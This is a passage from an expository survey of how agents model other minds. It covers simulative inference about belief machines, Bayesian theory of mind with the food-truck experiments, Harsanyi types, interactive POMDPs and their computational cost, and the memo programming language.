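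3. By commutativity, one can move Ann's sentences to the front. The sequence φ₁, ..., φₙ, χ₁, ..., χₘ is loss-free and leads to Bel(S).
4. After φ₁, ..., φₙ alone, the machine believes ψ, because this is what Ann found when she ran it. It then receives χ₁, ..., χₘ without losing any belief, so it still believes ψ at the end. At that point it has exactly Bob's beliefs, so Bob believes ψ.

Ann has in effect run the beginning of a longer simulation. She could not have finished it because she does not know the sentences χ₁, ..., χₘ, but as long as both machines meet the constraints, the rest would not have overturned her result. Her list of Bob's beliefs can therefore be very short. He may have noticed the coin's date and recognised it as a doubled die, but nothing he has noticed can undo a conclusion that Ann has correctly drawn from the beliefs she knows about.

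The theorem also doesn't depend on how Bob reached his beliefs. He may have made mistakes and corrected them, because finite basis requires only that a fresh machine could have reached the same beliefs without corrections.

### A machine that meets the constraints

Kaplan and Schubert built a simple machine to show that a machine can meet these constraints and still revise its beliefs. It stores clauses in the order it learned them. A clause is a statement made up of one or more alternatives joined by "or". To answer a question, the machine breaks the sentence into clauses and, for each one, checks whether a stored clause subsumes it. Roughly, one clause subsumes another if all of its alternatives also appear in the other. A machine that has stored "the coin landed heads" therefore answers yes to "the coin landed heads or tails".

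When the machine receives a new sentence that it already believes, it does nothing. Otherwise, if it believes the opposite, it discards enough old clauses to remove the contradiction, giving up older information before newer, and then adds the sentence to its list. If it believes neither, it just adds the sentence. Suppose it has learned that the coin landed heads and, later, that the coin is a penny. If it now receives "it is not both heads and a penny", it gives up "heads" and keeps "penny".

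This machine satisfies closure because it does nothing when it receives a sentence it already believes. It satisfies finite basis because telling a fresh machine the stored clauses one at a time gives it the same beliefs. It satisfies commutativity because ASK ignores the order of the list. The order in which the machine learned its clauses matters only when it resolves a contradiction, and commutativity applies only to sequences that cause no loss.

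The machine is a weak reasoner, though. If it has learned "heads or tails" and "not tails", it answers no to "heads", because neither stored clause subsumes "heads" on its own. Kaplan and Schubert criticise other logics for being unable to predict that someone who believes that Fido is a terrier, and that terriers are dogs, also believes that Fido is a dog, but their own example machine would not draw that conclusion either. The example shows that a machine can revise its beliefs and still meet the constraints, but it does not show how much everyday inference such a machine could perform.

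### Where simulation misleads

Much everyday inference breaks commutativity because people draw conclusions they would withdraw if they learned more. Such reasoning is called defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives the example of Tweety. If we learn that Tweety is a bird, we infer that it flies, because birds usually fly. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we have good reason to withdraw the inference.

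Suppose Ann and Bob each have a copy of a machine that believes whatever it receives about what kind of animal Tweety is. It also believes that Tweety flies if it has received "Tweety is a bird" but not "Tweety is a penguin". Bob believes that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, but Ann knows only that he believes Tweety is a bird. She enters "Tweety is a bird" into a fresh copy of the machine, which answers yes to "Tweety flies". She wrongly concludes that Bob believes Tweety flies.

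| Order of telling | Beliefs after the first sentence | Beliefs after the second sentence | Belief lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin, then bird | penguin | penguin, bird | none |
| Bird, then penguin | bird, flies | bird, penguin | flies |

Both orders end with the same beliefs, but commutativity also requires that if one order is loss-free, the other is too. The proof fails at the step that moves Ann's sentence to the front. The machine can reach Bob's own beliefs without a loss if it is told "penguin" before "bird", but if "bird" comes first, it forms a belief that it later has to give up.

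Kaplan and Schubert point out that no machine of this kind can satisfy both finite basis and commutativity. If no loss-free sequence leads to Bob's beliefs, finite basis fails. If one does, closure implies that adding "Tweety is a bird" to the end leaves the machine's beliefs unchanged. But moving that sentence to the front makes the machine believe that Tweety flies and then lose the belief, so commutativity fails.

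This excludes a lot of ordinary reasoning, apparently including the example of Mary and the thunder, since clouds and thunder do not guarantee rain and Mary might also believe that the storm is moving away. *Simulative Inference About Nonmonotonic Reasoners* (Kaplan 1998) presents a different form of simulative inference that is sound even for some machines that reason defeasibly. According to Kaplan and Schubert, it depends on weaker constraints. Ann can therefore still simulate some defeasible reasoners, but she cannot use the original rule to do it.

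Closure can also fail, for example if a machine stops reasoning after a fixed number of steps. Suppose Bob has learned that it is Monday, that the museum is shut on Mondays, and that the café is shut whenever the museum is, but his machine can take only one step from what he has learned. He concludes that the museum is shut, but he would need a second step to conclude that the café is. Ann knows only that he believes that the museum is shut and that the café is shut whenever the museum is. Because she starts from his conclusion, her machine reaches "the café is shut" in one step, and she wrongly ascribes this belief to him.

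Haas's method does not depend on closure, so it applies to a wider range of reasoners. But it requires Ann to know that Bob has wondered whether the café is shut. This can be hard to find out, though she may learn it if Bob asks the question aloud or if she asks him.

### What the target does not believe

A partial list is much less useful for working out what Bob does not believe. If Ann's machine returns no for "the coin is dated 1982", the date does not follow from the beliefs she has attributed to him, but he may still believe it because he has read it off the coin.

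The problem becomes worse if the machine can report on its own lack of beliefs. Suppose it answers yes to "I do not believe that the coin is dated 1982" whenever that is true. Ann tells a fresh machine that the coin landed heads, and it answers yes to this sentence. By the simulative rule, she would conclude that Bob believes that he does not believe the coin is dated 1982. But if Bob has seen that date on the coin, her conclusion is false. Such a machine violates finite basis, because in its initial state it already believes that it does not believe the coin is dated 1982, and no loss-free sequence can remove that belief.

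Ann can still draw some conclusions about what Bob does not believe. Kaplan and Schubert prove that if a machine fails to believe all of φ₁, ..., φₙ after receiving them, then no agent with that kind of machine can believe them all at once. Their clause machine, for instance, never believes both "heads" and "not heads", so if Ann knows that Bob believes "heads", she can conclude that he does not believe "not heads".

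She can also reason backwards from a belief that she knows Bob lacks. If her machine derives ψ from φ₁ and φ₂, and Bob believes φ₁ but not ψ, then he cannot believe φ₂. These inferences require either a conflict between beliefs or independent evidence that Bob lacks a particular belief, and a partial list of his beliefs seldom provides either on its own.

### Premises the modeller cannot state

To simulate Bob's reasoning, Ann has to tell her machine particular sentences, but if she doesn't know which of several things he believes, she can run the simulation once for each possibility. In the coin example, she knows only that he believes it landed heads or believes it landed tails. Suppose Bob also believes that he must pay for lunch if the coin landed heads and for dinner if it landed tails. Suppose too that both their machines can draw the obvious conclusions. One run concludes that he will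 pay for lunch, and the other that he will pay for dinner. Ann can infer that Bob believes one or the other, although she doesn't know which.

Ann cannot do this for every possible telephone number, but Kaplan and Schubert's logic lets her use a placeholder. Suppose she knows that there is some number that Pat believes to be Mary's, and that he believes Mike has the same number as Mary. She makes up a new name, k, for the unknown number and tells her machine "Mary's number is k" and "Mike's number is the same as Mary's". If the machine can reason about equality, it will answer yes to "Mike's number is k". Ann can then drop the name k and conclude that there is some number that Pat believes to be Mike's, though she never learns which number it is.

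For this to be sound, the machine must have an unlimited supply of names that it does not treat specially. Kaplan and Schubert add a fourth constraint, monotonicity under substitution, which mainly requires that if the machine draws a conclusion about a suitable placeholder, it also draws the corresponding conclusion about any other name put in its place. This applies only if the machine can accept the premises in that form without losing a belief. The reverse need not hold. A machine with built-in beliefs about numbers may conclude that Mary's number is even from "Mary's number is 5766", but cannot from "Mary's number is k". Pat may therefore draw conclusions that Ann's simulation misses.

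Ann also can't tell from the placeholder what Pat can do with his belief. Kaplan and Schubert's logic counts a belief about the number whatever name Pat uses for it, even "Mary's number". To predict that Pat can dial the number, Ann still needs something like Haas's requirement that he represent it as a numeral. Konolige's model is stricter, because it gives each thing one standard name for each agent and counts only beliefs that use that name.

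### One machine for everybody

All these results assume that Ann and Bob have the same belief machine, so any difference between their beliefs comes from what they have learned. Kaplan and Schubert consider this assumption accurate for artificial agents built in the same way and a reasonable first approximation for people. Agents with the same machine could still use different methods, because the machine could learn new rules of inference.

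Still, Oscar's exam shows that simulation can give the wrong result. If Cassie and Oscar had the same machine and it met the constraints, she could infer from his failure to draw the conclusion that he hadn't grasped one of the premises. If he did grasp them all, his machine must be different from hers. When two agents reason in similar but not identical ways, Kaplan and Schubert recommend treating the results of simulation as defaults, as SIMBA does.

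The logic has another limit, which would remain even if everyone had the same machine. For some machines, no set of inference rules is complete, meaning that no set can derive everything that follows from the modeller's information. Kaplan and Schubert consider a machine that believes exactly the sentences it has received and infers nothing. If Bob has this machine, he has received only finitely many sentences, so he can believe of each thing that exists that it has some property only if there are finitely many things. This statement about Bob is therefore inconsistent with any theory that can be true only if there are infinitely many things, and a complete set of rules could always derive a contradiction from the two. But then one could use the rules to decide whether any given finite theory can be true in a world with finitely many things, which would solve the halting problem, and no procedure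 can do that.

This is less of a problem in practice. Kaplan and Schubert show that their rules can expose any contradiction in a large part of the language, provided the modeller makes no claims of the form "for every x, the target believes something about x". This restriction excludes statements such as McCarthy's that Lassie knows the location of every one of her puppies. Konolige proved a general completeness theorem for his own logic, but the proof depends on letting a believer start with infinitely many base beliefs, which no real agent could have learned.

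### Simulation and theory

Philosophers have argued about whether people understand one another by simulation. *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, by Nichols, Stich and colleagues, traces the current debate to papers by Gordon in 1986 and Goldman in 1989. Gordon and Goldman proposed that we predict what somebody will do by taking our own decision-making system "off line", so that its decisions don't lead to action, and giving it the other person's beliefs and desires as pretend inputs. Its decision becomes our prediction. The rival view, theory-theory, is that we rely on a body of information about how minds work, much as we use a rough understanding of mechanics to predict where a ball will land.

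The two views can be hard to tell apart because they can lead to the same prediction. In an example from Stich and Nichols, Sven believes that all Italians like pasta, and he learns that Maria is Italian. We predict that he will say Maria likes pasta. We might do this by reasoning from his premises ourselves and attributing the conclusion to him, or by applying a tacit theory of how people draw inferences.

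Nichols and colleagues propose a test they call cognitive penetrability, which uses a task where people are likely to lack some important information about how others behave. This gap should make people's predictions worse if they predict from a theory, but should make no difference if they predict by simulation, because they then don't consult such information. Nichols and colleagues report experiments that they think count against simulation as an account of how we predict behaviour. They accept simulation more readily in other cases. For instance, they find plausible Paul Harris's suggestion that we predict which sentences other speakers of our language will find grammatical by checking how the sentences sound to us.

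However, a wrong prediction does not by itself show that someone was using a theory. A simulator will also go wrong if the pretend inputs leave out something important. The theorem about belief machines does not help here, because decisions can change when a person acquires a new belief. If Pat wants to talk to Mary and knows her number, Ann will use her own decision-making system to predict that he calls, but he probably won't if he also believes that Mary is asleep. To use the test against simulation, one therefore has to show that people had the right inputs and still predicted wrongly.

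Harris also described a simpler form of simulation that skips the reasoning. To predict what Bill Clinton would name as the capital of California, we just check what we think it is. This works only if the modeller has an answer. Ann doesn't know the number Pat will dial, so she cannot predict it by searching her own memory.

According to Barnden, artificial intelligence researchers had a more practical reason to use simulation, which was to save computation. In his example, a program attributes three beliefs to Xavier: Mike is tall, Sue is short if Mike is tall, and Sue is clever if she is short. To simulate Xavier, the program removes the label "Xavier believes" from these sentences, takes two ordinary steps of reasoning to reach "Sue is clever", and puts the label back. It could instead apply a rule such as "if A believes P, and A believes that if P then Q, then A believes Q", but then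 it would have to carry the label through every step and check each time that the same agent filled every place marked A.

If this principle were written as an explicit axiom, the program would have to do even more work. It would fill in the axiom for the case at hand and then take two steps for each one Xavier takes. Simulation removes and restores the labels only once, so it saves more work as the chain of reasoning gets longer.

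Barnden's comparison also makes the philosophical distinction less clear. A program that applies the rule about A's beliefs contains a procedure that behaves as though it had a theory, but no statement of that theory. If such a program uses short tags instead of full labels, as one by Dinsmore did, it can carry them from step to step with little computation, and Barnden considers this closer to simulation.

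A modeller can also combine the two approaches. Barnden was building a program that uses simulation only to suggest conclusions, and uses everyday ideas about minds to help decide which ones to ascribe. If a speaker says that Xavier "hadn't brought the ideas together in his mind", the program can infer that Xavier has not drawn the simulated conclusion.

### Inferring a goal through one's own policy

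A modeller can also use simulation in reverse, to infer a target's goal from its actions. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) did this in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that learned to play games by trial and error. Each agent was given its own goal but not the other player's. Its policy was a neural network that took in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal, and output a probability for each possible action.

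To improve its estimate of the other player's goal, the agent ran its own network from that player's position, with the estimated goal in place of its own. It compared the prediction with what the other player did, and adjusted the estimate to make that action more probable. Raileanu and colleagues found that agents learned better policies in both cooperative and competitive games by using these estimates.

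By running its own reasoning on another player's premises, a modeller can infer a goal it did not know in advance, but only if its own network can represent that goal. It also cannot distinguish two goals that would lead it to act the same way. If the other player follows a different policy, the modeller may infer the wrong goal, because it looks for the goal that would have led the modeller itself to act that way.

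## Spreading probability over the minds another might have

A modeller can consider several minds the target might have, instead of assuming that the target thinks as it does. It gives each candidate a probability and revises these probabilities as it watches the target act. By Bayes' rule, each candidate's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability that a target with that mind would have acted as observed. The modeller may never learn which candidate is right, but it can still predict the target by averaging the candidates' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

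### Finding a prize by watching someone else

Suppose somebody has hidden a prize on the left or the right, with equal probability, and the modeller did not see where. The target knows where the prize is with probability 0.7, and otherwise picks a side at random and believes the prize is there. With probability 0.8, the target then moves to the side where it believes the prize is, and otherwise it moves to the other side by mistake.

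The target's belief is right with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 for knowing plus 0.15 for a lucky guess. This leaves four cases. The modeller sees the target move left.

| Prize | Target believes | Probability before the move | Chance of moving left | Product | Probability after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.425 | 0.8 | 0.340 | 0.68 |
| left | right | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
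| right | left | 0.075 | 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.12 |
| right | right | 0.425 | 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.17 |

The products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The probability that the target believes "left" has risen from 0.5 to 0.80 (0.68 + 0.12). This raises the probability that the prize is on the left from 0.5 to 0.71 (0.68 + 0.03), even though the modeller still does not know what the target believes.

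If the target moves left a second time, with an independent chance of making a mistake, the two probabilities rise to about 0.94 and 0.81. The second can never pass 0.85, however often the target moves left, because even a target known to believe "left" may have guessed wrong.

The modeller can also learn how well informed the target is. If, after the first move, the modeller finds that the prize is on the left, the probability that the target knew where it was rises from 0.7 to 0.79. If the prize is on the right, this probability falls to 0.48. Ann could not make this kind of inference when Bob might have misread the coin, because her four possible worlds had no probabilities.

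This assumes that the target wants the prize. If the target were equally likely to want to avoid the prize, the modeller could learn nothing about its belief from the move, since a target that believes the prize is on the right and wants to stay away also tends to go left. The modeller therefore has to work out beliefs and desires together.

### The food-truck experiments

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) proposed a computational account of how people spread probability over the minds another agent might have. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a model of this kind against people's judgements.

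In one experiment, participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office, but a building hides the far spot. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appeared in the animation.

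The model describes the student as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard way to describe an agent that has to act without knowing exactly what state the world is in. It specifies the possible states, the actions, how actions change the state, what the agent might observe in each state, and the rewards. The agent holds a probability for each state, updates these after every observation, and plans for the highest expected reward. An observer who assumes all this can reason backwards from one action:

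Pr(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ Pr(action | new belief, desires) × Pr(new belief | percept, old belief) × Pr(percept | situation) × Pr(old belief, desires, situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right plays the same role as 0.8 and 0.2 in the prize example. The next two describe how the student forms his beliefs from what he can see, and the last gives the probabilities the observer starts with.

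In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people knew which of three food carts the target liked best but could not see where the carts were. The target could see any cart in his line of sight. Participants used his path to rate how likely each of the six possible arrangements of the carts was.

Baker and colleagues also tested three simpler models. One assumed that the target always knows the true state of the world, and another assumed that he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third left out mental states and predicted the ratings directly from his movements towards or away from each spot. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement, where 1 is a perfect fit.

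| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Target always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement-cue model predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason about minds. The hidden carts are better evidence because the full model did much better than the cue model there, even though the cue model had 48 weights fitted to the data and nobody asked the participants about mental states.

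The 0.91 correlation for desires is also weaker evidence for the model than it appears. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck", and once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no significant correlation with people's desire ratings. A modest correlation remained for beliefs. Even a close match between the model's predictions and people's ratings does not show that people carry out the model's calculation. Baker and colleagues claim only that people's conclusions match its results, and suggest that people may reach them by a quicker method, such as estimating desires first and then beliefs.

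### Harsanyi's types

The student takes no interest in what the observer thinks of him, but two competing firms each want to know what the other believes. Firm A wants to know firm B's costs, what B believes about A's costs, and what B thinks A believes, and B wants to know the same about A. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought that this infinite regress was the main reason why game theorists had made so little progress with players who lack information about one another. If each expectation is a probability distribution, then an expectation about an expectation is a distribution over distributions, and so on.

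He solved this by putting everything private about a player into a single description, called the player's type. It includes the player's payoffs, resources and beliefs about the other players. One then treats the game as if each player's type had first been drawn at random from a joint distribution that all the players know, and each player had learned only its own type.

To see how this ends the regress, suppose that each of two firms has either low or high costs. Both have low costs with probability 0.4, both have high costs with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A firm with low costs therefore gives probability 0.8 to its rival having low costs too. A low-cost rival would be 80% sure that the firm's costs are low, and a high-cost rival only 20% sure, so the firm gives probability 0.8 to its rival holding the first belief and 0.2 to its holding the second.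 The firm can work out the next order of beliefs in the same way. The four probabilities determine the whole chain, so nobody has to write it down.

This method requires everyone to start from the same four numbers. Harsanyi assumed this for most of his analysis, though he later extended the theory to players whose probabilities could not all come from the same starting numbers.

A type can also record whether a player is informed at all. Harsanyi treated uncertainty about whether another player knows of an event as uncertainty about which strategies that player can use. Bob can follow the plan "bet on heads if it landed heads and on tails if it landed tails" only if he has seen the coin, just as people can open Moore's safe only if they know the combination. Ann can therefore assign some probability to the type of Bob who has seen the coin and some to the type who hasn't.

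### The interactive POMDP

Game theorists usually solve such games by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's is a best reply to the others'. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011, first published in 2005), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that a game may have several equilibria, and that an equilibrium doesn't specify how to deal with someone who departs from it. Their alternative, the interactive POMDP, takes the point of view of one agent that has to predict another and then choose its own best action.

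An ordinary POMDP agent has beliefs about the state of the world. An interactive POMDP agent has beliefs about interactive states, which are pairs (s, m) of a physical state s and a model m of the target. The model may be a type, which includes the target's beliefs, actions, senses and rewards. A target of a given type chooses the action that is best given its beliefs and rewards. The model may also be something simpler without beliefs, such as a rule that makes every action equally likely.

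After each step, the modeller revises its belief b to a new belief b′. Leaving out its own action, which it knows, the update is:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × Pr(a | m) × T(s, a, s′) × O(s′, a, o) × Pr(m′ | m, a, s′)

The sum runs over every earlier state s, earlier model m and action a that the target might have taken. The factors are:

- b(s, m), the modeller's earlier probability for that state and model
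- Pr(a | m), the probability that a target of that kind would do a
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world would then move from s to s′
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the modeller would observe what it did observe, o
- Pr(m′ | m, a, s′), the probability that the target would observe something that changes its beliefs from those in m to those in m′

The last factor distinguishes this from an ordinary update. The modeller cannot see what the target observes, so it considers everything the target might have observed and works out how each possibility would change the target's beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can directly inspect or alter the other's beliefs, and that the agents affect each other only through the world.

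In one example, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. An agent gains 10 for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening for a growl, which indicates the tiger's door with 85% accuracy. Suppose the modeller knows that the target starts with no idea where the tiger is. Listening is then the target's best choice, so the modeller predicts that the target will listen. Afterwards the target will be 85% sure that the tiger is behind one of the doors, but the modeller does not know which one.

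The modeller now hears a growl from the left and no creak to suggest that the target has opened a door. The tiger is probably on the left, so the target probably heard a growl from there too, and the modeller assigns a probability of 0.745 to the target now favouring "left". The modeller is using what it has learned about the world to infer what the target believes, whereas in the prize example it used the target's behaviour to learn about the world.

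Spreading probability over the beliefs a target might have improves a modeller's predictions. In one case that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculated, the modeller at first had no idea what the target believed about the tiger. After one growl and no creak, it assigned a probability of 0.966 to the target listening again. A modeller that treated the target as a fixed source of noise would have stayed at 0.8 throughout. The better predictions made no difference to a modeller that planned only one step ahead, but they raised the expected reward of one that planned three steps ahead.

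### Where the recursion ends

The target's type includes its beliefs, which may include beliefs about the modeller. To keep the calculation finite, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else's actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 targets, a level-2 agent also considers level-1 targets, and so on. Every chain ends in an agent that models nobody. In these terms, the observer in the food-truck experiments is at level 1 and the student is at level 0.

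This is a form of level-k reasoning, in which an agent at level k predicts others by assuming they reason at a lower level. Suppose someone who doesn't think about it usually hides things on the left. A seeker one level up looks on the left, and a hider one level above that hides things on the right. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) uses the same hierarchy but starts counting at −1, with an agent that only reacts to what others do.

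### Tracking a person's mistaken beliefs about an agent

An agent can notice that somebody has the wrong idea about it with two levels of nesting. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a virtual learner that tracks what its human teacher thinks it knows. The teacher conveys a rule by sorting cards that vary in colour, fill, number and shape. The rule might be "red cards go in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2", in which case cards of the remaining colour can go in either bin. After each card the learner says what it believes, and the teacher ends the session when convinced that the learner knows the rule.

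The learner considers candidate teachers that differ in the strength of two biases. A teacher relying on the representativeness heuristic keeps showing cards that resemble the rule and neglects those that would eliminate alternatives. A teacher with confirmation bias expects the learner's statements to be about the rule being taught. The learner gives more probability to candidates that would have placed the same cards as the real teacher. When the learner infers that the teacher has misjudged what it knows, it adds a statement about this, for example that the teacher seems to want it to know that the rule concerns shape, but fill is still possible.

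Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people who each taught three learners. Only one of these, the full learner, modelled the teacher. To keep the comparison fair, the other two could also make two statements at once, one when the full model would have done so and the other at random times. After two-statement feedback, people chose more informative cards for the full learner than for either of the others. They also rated its feedback as more useful (3.62 on average, against 3.14 for each of the others).

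The practical benefits were small. People did not spend significantly less time teaching the full learner or feel more confident in it, and the evidence that they needed fewer cards was marginal. Many said they could not tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues put this down partly to how simple the task was. They also used the interactive POMDP only to track beliefs, not to plan the learner's actions, which would have taken the most computation.

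### How the candidates multiply

This approach takes a lot of computation because beliefs can be about other beliefs. If a target's only relevant belief is how likely it is that the prize is on the left, rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 11 candidates, from 0 to 1. If the target also has a belief about which of those 11 beliefs someone else holds, again in tenths, there are 184,756 candidates, one for each way to share ten tenths among 11 possibilities, even ignoring what the target itself thinks about the prize. One more level brings the number to about 10⁴⁶.

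No modeller can consider every possible model of another agent, so it has to choose a few at each level, and the work still grows quickly. According to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, an agent at level l that considers M models at each level has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is roughly 10 problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and each can be hard by itself.

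Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation by sampling a limited number of possible beliefs at each level and updating only those. This leaves fewer beliefs to track, but the modeller still faces a huge number of possible plans.

### Bounds on depth, memory and computation

In practice, the modeller uses a bounded opponent model, which limits the modelled agent's depth of nesting, memory or computation in advance.

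A bound on depth limits how many layers of beliefs about beliefs the target can have. A target at level 1 may reason very well about the physical world and remember everything it has seen, but it has no beliefs about what anyone else believes about the target itself.

A bound on memory limits how much of the past can affect what the target does. Modellers usually impose one by treating the target as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines an action, and each observation moves the machine to a state. A player that copies its opponent's last move needs only two states, but one that gives up after five refusals in a row needs more. The list of possible automata is finite. With two actions, two possible observations and a fixed starting state, there are 64 ways to build a two-state automaton and 5,832 ways to build one with three states. Because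 an automaton has no beliefs to nest, the modeller need not ask how deeply the target reasons, but also cannot use the automaton to find out what the target thinks.

Limited computation restricts how much the target can work out before it acts. Haas's Pat, for instance, can't dial a number he knows only as six times thirty-one squared until he has done the multiplication. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi suggest adding facts such as processor speed and available memory to a target's type, which would improve predictions but complicate the model.

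A modeller may also simplify the target just to save itself work. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) describes how agents do this in PsychSim, a program for simulating social interaction. An agent's models of others usually leave out variables that make little difference to its own rewards, regardless of what the others can compute. To allow for the resulting errors, the agent expects others to choose the best action usually, but not always.

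### When the true mind is not on the list

Callaghan and colleagues first tested their learner on simulated teachers. By the end of a session with a biased teacher, it gave probability 0.99 to the correct teacher model, which the researchers had included in its list of candidates. But nobody can be sure that the list contains a good description of any of the 30 human teachers. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the listed candidates, so it cannot identify the right model if that model is missing.

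The modeller's predictions will become accurate in the long run if its prior satisfies a condition called absolute continuity, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi take from Kalai and Lehrer (1993). This means that the modeller must not completely rule out anything that has a positive chance of happening. Formally, let P be the true probability distribution over the possible histories of an interaction that goes on forever, and let Q be the distribution the modeller expects at the start, averaging over its candidates. Then for every set E of possible histories, if Q(E) = 0, P(E) must also be 0.

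A prior satisfies this condition if it contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive probability w to the way the target actually behaves. Then Q(E) is at least w × P(E) for every E, so Q(E) can be zero only if P(E) is. The candidate given this probability need not have the target's mind, as long as it behaves identically to the target in every situation that could arise. But if two types always behave alike, the modeller can't learn which one the target is, however long it watches.

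The condition is stricter than it may seem, because it covers infinite histories. Suppose the target always sees where the prize is, and in each round moves towards it with probability 0.6. The modeller learns after each round where the prize was, and it considers two candidates, one that moves towards the prize with probability 0.8 and one that moves at random. Both give every finite run of moves a positive probability, so the modeller never sees anything it thought impossible. But the modeller is certain that the long-run frequency of moves towards the prize will be either 0.8 or 0.5, when it will be 0.6.

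After 100 rounds, in 60 of which the target moves towards the prize, the evidence favours the random candidate by about 4,700 to one. The modeller becomes almost certain that the target ignores where the prize is, although the target knows its location every time. The modeller's predictions are off by only 0.1, which matters little for predicting the next move, but the mistake seriously misleads a modeller that wants to know what the target believes.

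Researchers often assume that the problem does not arise. Alon and colleagues assume that an agent's prior covers the targets below it in the hierarchy, so that only deception by a deeper reasoner can mislead it. A modeller can do better by checking how well its candidates predict. In the example, even the better candidate predicts an average of 50 moves towards the prize in 100 rounds, with only about a 3% chance of 60 or more. After 1,000 rounds, with about 600 such moves, chance would no longer be a credible explanation.

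The modeller would then know that its list was wrong, but not what to add. According to Gurney and colleagues, a PsychSim agent can start with a few simple models of others and add more when none explains what it sees. It can add only models it can describe, so Ann, who lacks the concept of a doubled die, still could not add a model of Bob in which he believes the coin is a doubled die.

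## A language built for describing minds

Each model in the last section covers one kind of situation. The food-truck model contains two parking spots and a building, and the tiger problem contains two doors. People can think about minds in both settings, and in others that no researcher has described. *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, 2025) proposes treating this general ability as a programming language specialised for setting up and solving problems about other minds. On this view, a model of a student looking for lunch is a program written in that language, and a theory of mind is the language itself, including the rules that decide which programs make sense. We can then find out what a modeller can represent by checking which statements its language allows.

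### From fixed networks to programs

Earlier, cognitive scientists tried to describe a theory of mind as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes stand for uncertain things and whose arrows show what influences what. In 2006 Noah Goodman and colleagues used two such networks to model how children come to understand false beliefs. In the simpler network, an agent acts on the true state of the world, while in the other it acts on a belief that depends on what it has perceived. A learner that starts with the simpler network can switch to the other after seeing enough behaviour.

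But a network has a fixed number of nodes, so one drawn for a single person cannot include a second. It also cannot represent Ann inferring what Bob has inferred, because that requires one inference inside another.

Causal grammars, which Tenenbaum and two colleagues proposed in 2007, solve the problem of size by generating networks, much as the grammar of English generates sentences. From the rule that beliefs and desires influence actions, a causal grammar could generate a network with one belief, two desires and three actions, or a much larger one. But each is still a Bayesian network, so the grammar cannot produce beliefs about beliefs.

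Universal probabilistic programming languages, such as Church and WebPPL, can describe how one agent reasons about another. They add random draws and Bayesian inference to an ordinary programming language, and they let a program run one inference inside another. To infer somebody's goal, for example, a program can compute what a planner would do under each possible goal and compare the results with what the person did.

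This power makes it hard to say exactly what some programs mean. In *Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"*, Zhang and Amin (2022) had to develop a new formal account for programs that combine nested inference with unrestricted recursion. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum object that Church and WebPPL contain no theory of mind, so these languages don't encode what the programmer knows about how minds work and accept programs that contradict it.

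### The four statements of memo

Their alternative is memo, short for "mental models". It is a domain-specific language, one built for a single kind of problem, as SQL is for searching databases. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a practical tool that lets researchers write faster models with less code. Several research groups have adopted it. Its core consists of four kinds of statement about agents.

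| Statement | What it means |
|---|---|
| `Ali: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=...)` | Ali picks a bar, "with probability proportional" to the expression that follows |
| `Zoe: knows Ali.bar` | Zoe has the true answer to which bar Ali picked |
| `Zoe: observes Ali.bar is Zoe.bar` | Zoe finds that they picked the same bar, and revises her beliefs |
| `Zoe: thinks[...]` | The statements in the brackets make up Zoe's own model of the situation |

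Only `thinks` is recursive, because only it can contain other statements, including another `thinks`. A programmer can therefore write that Zoe thinks that Ali thinks that Zoe will stay at home, and can nest such beliefs to any depth.

### Zoe and Ali

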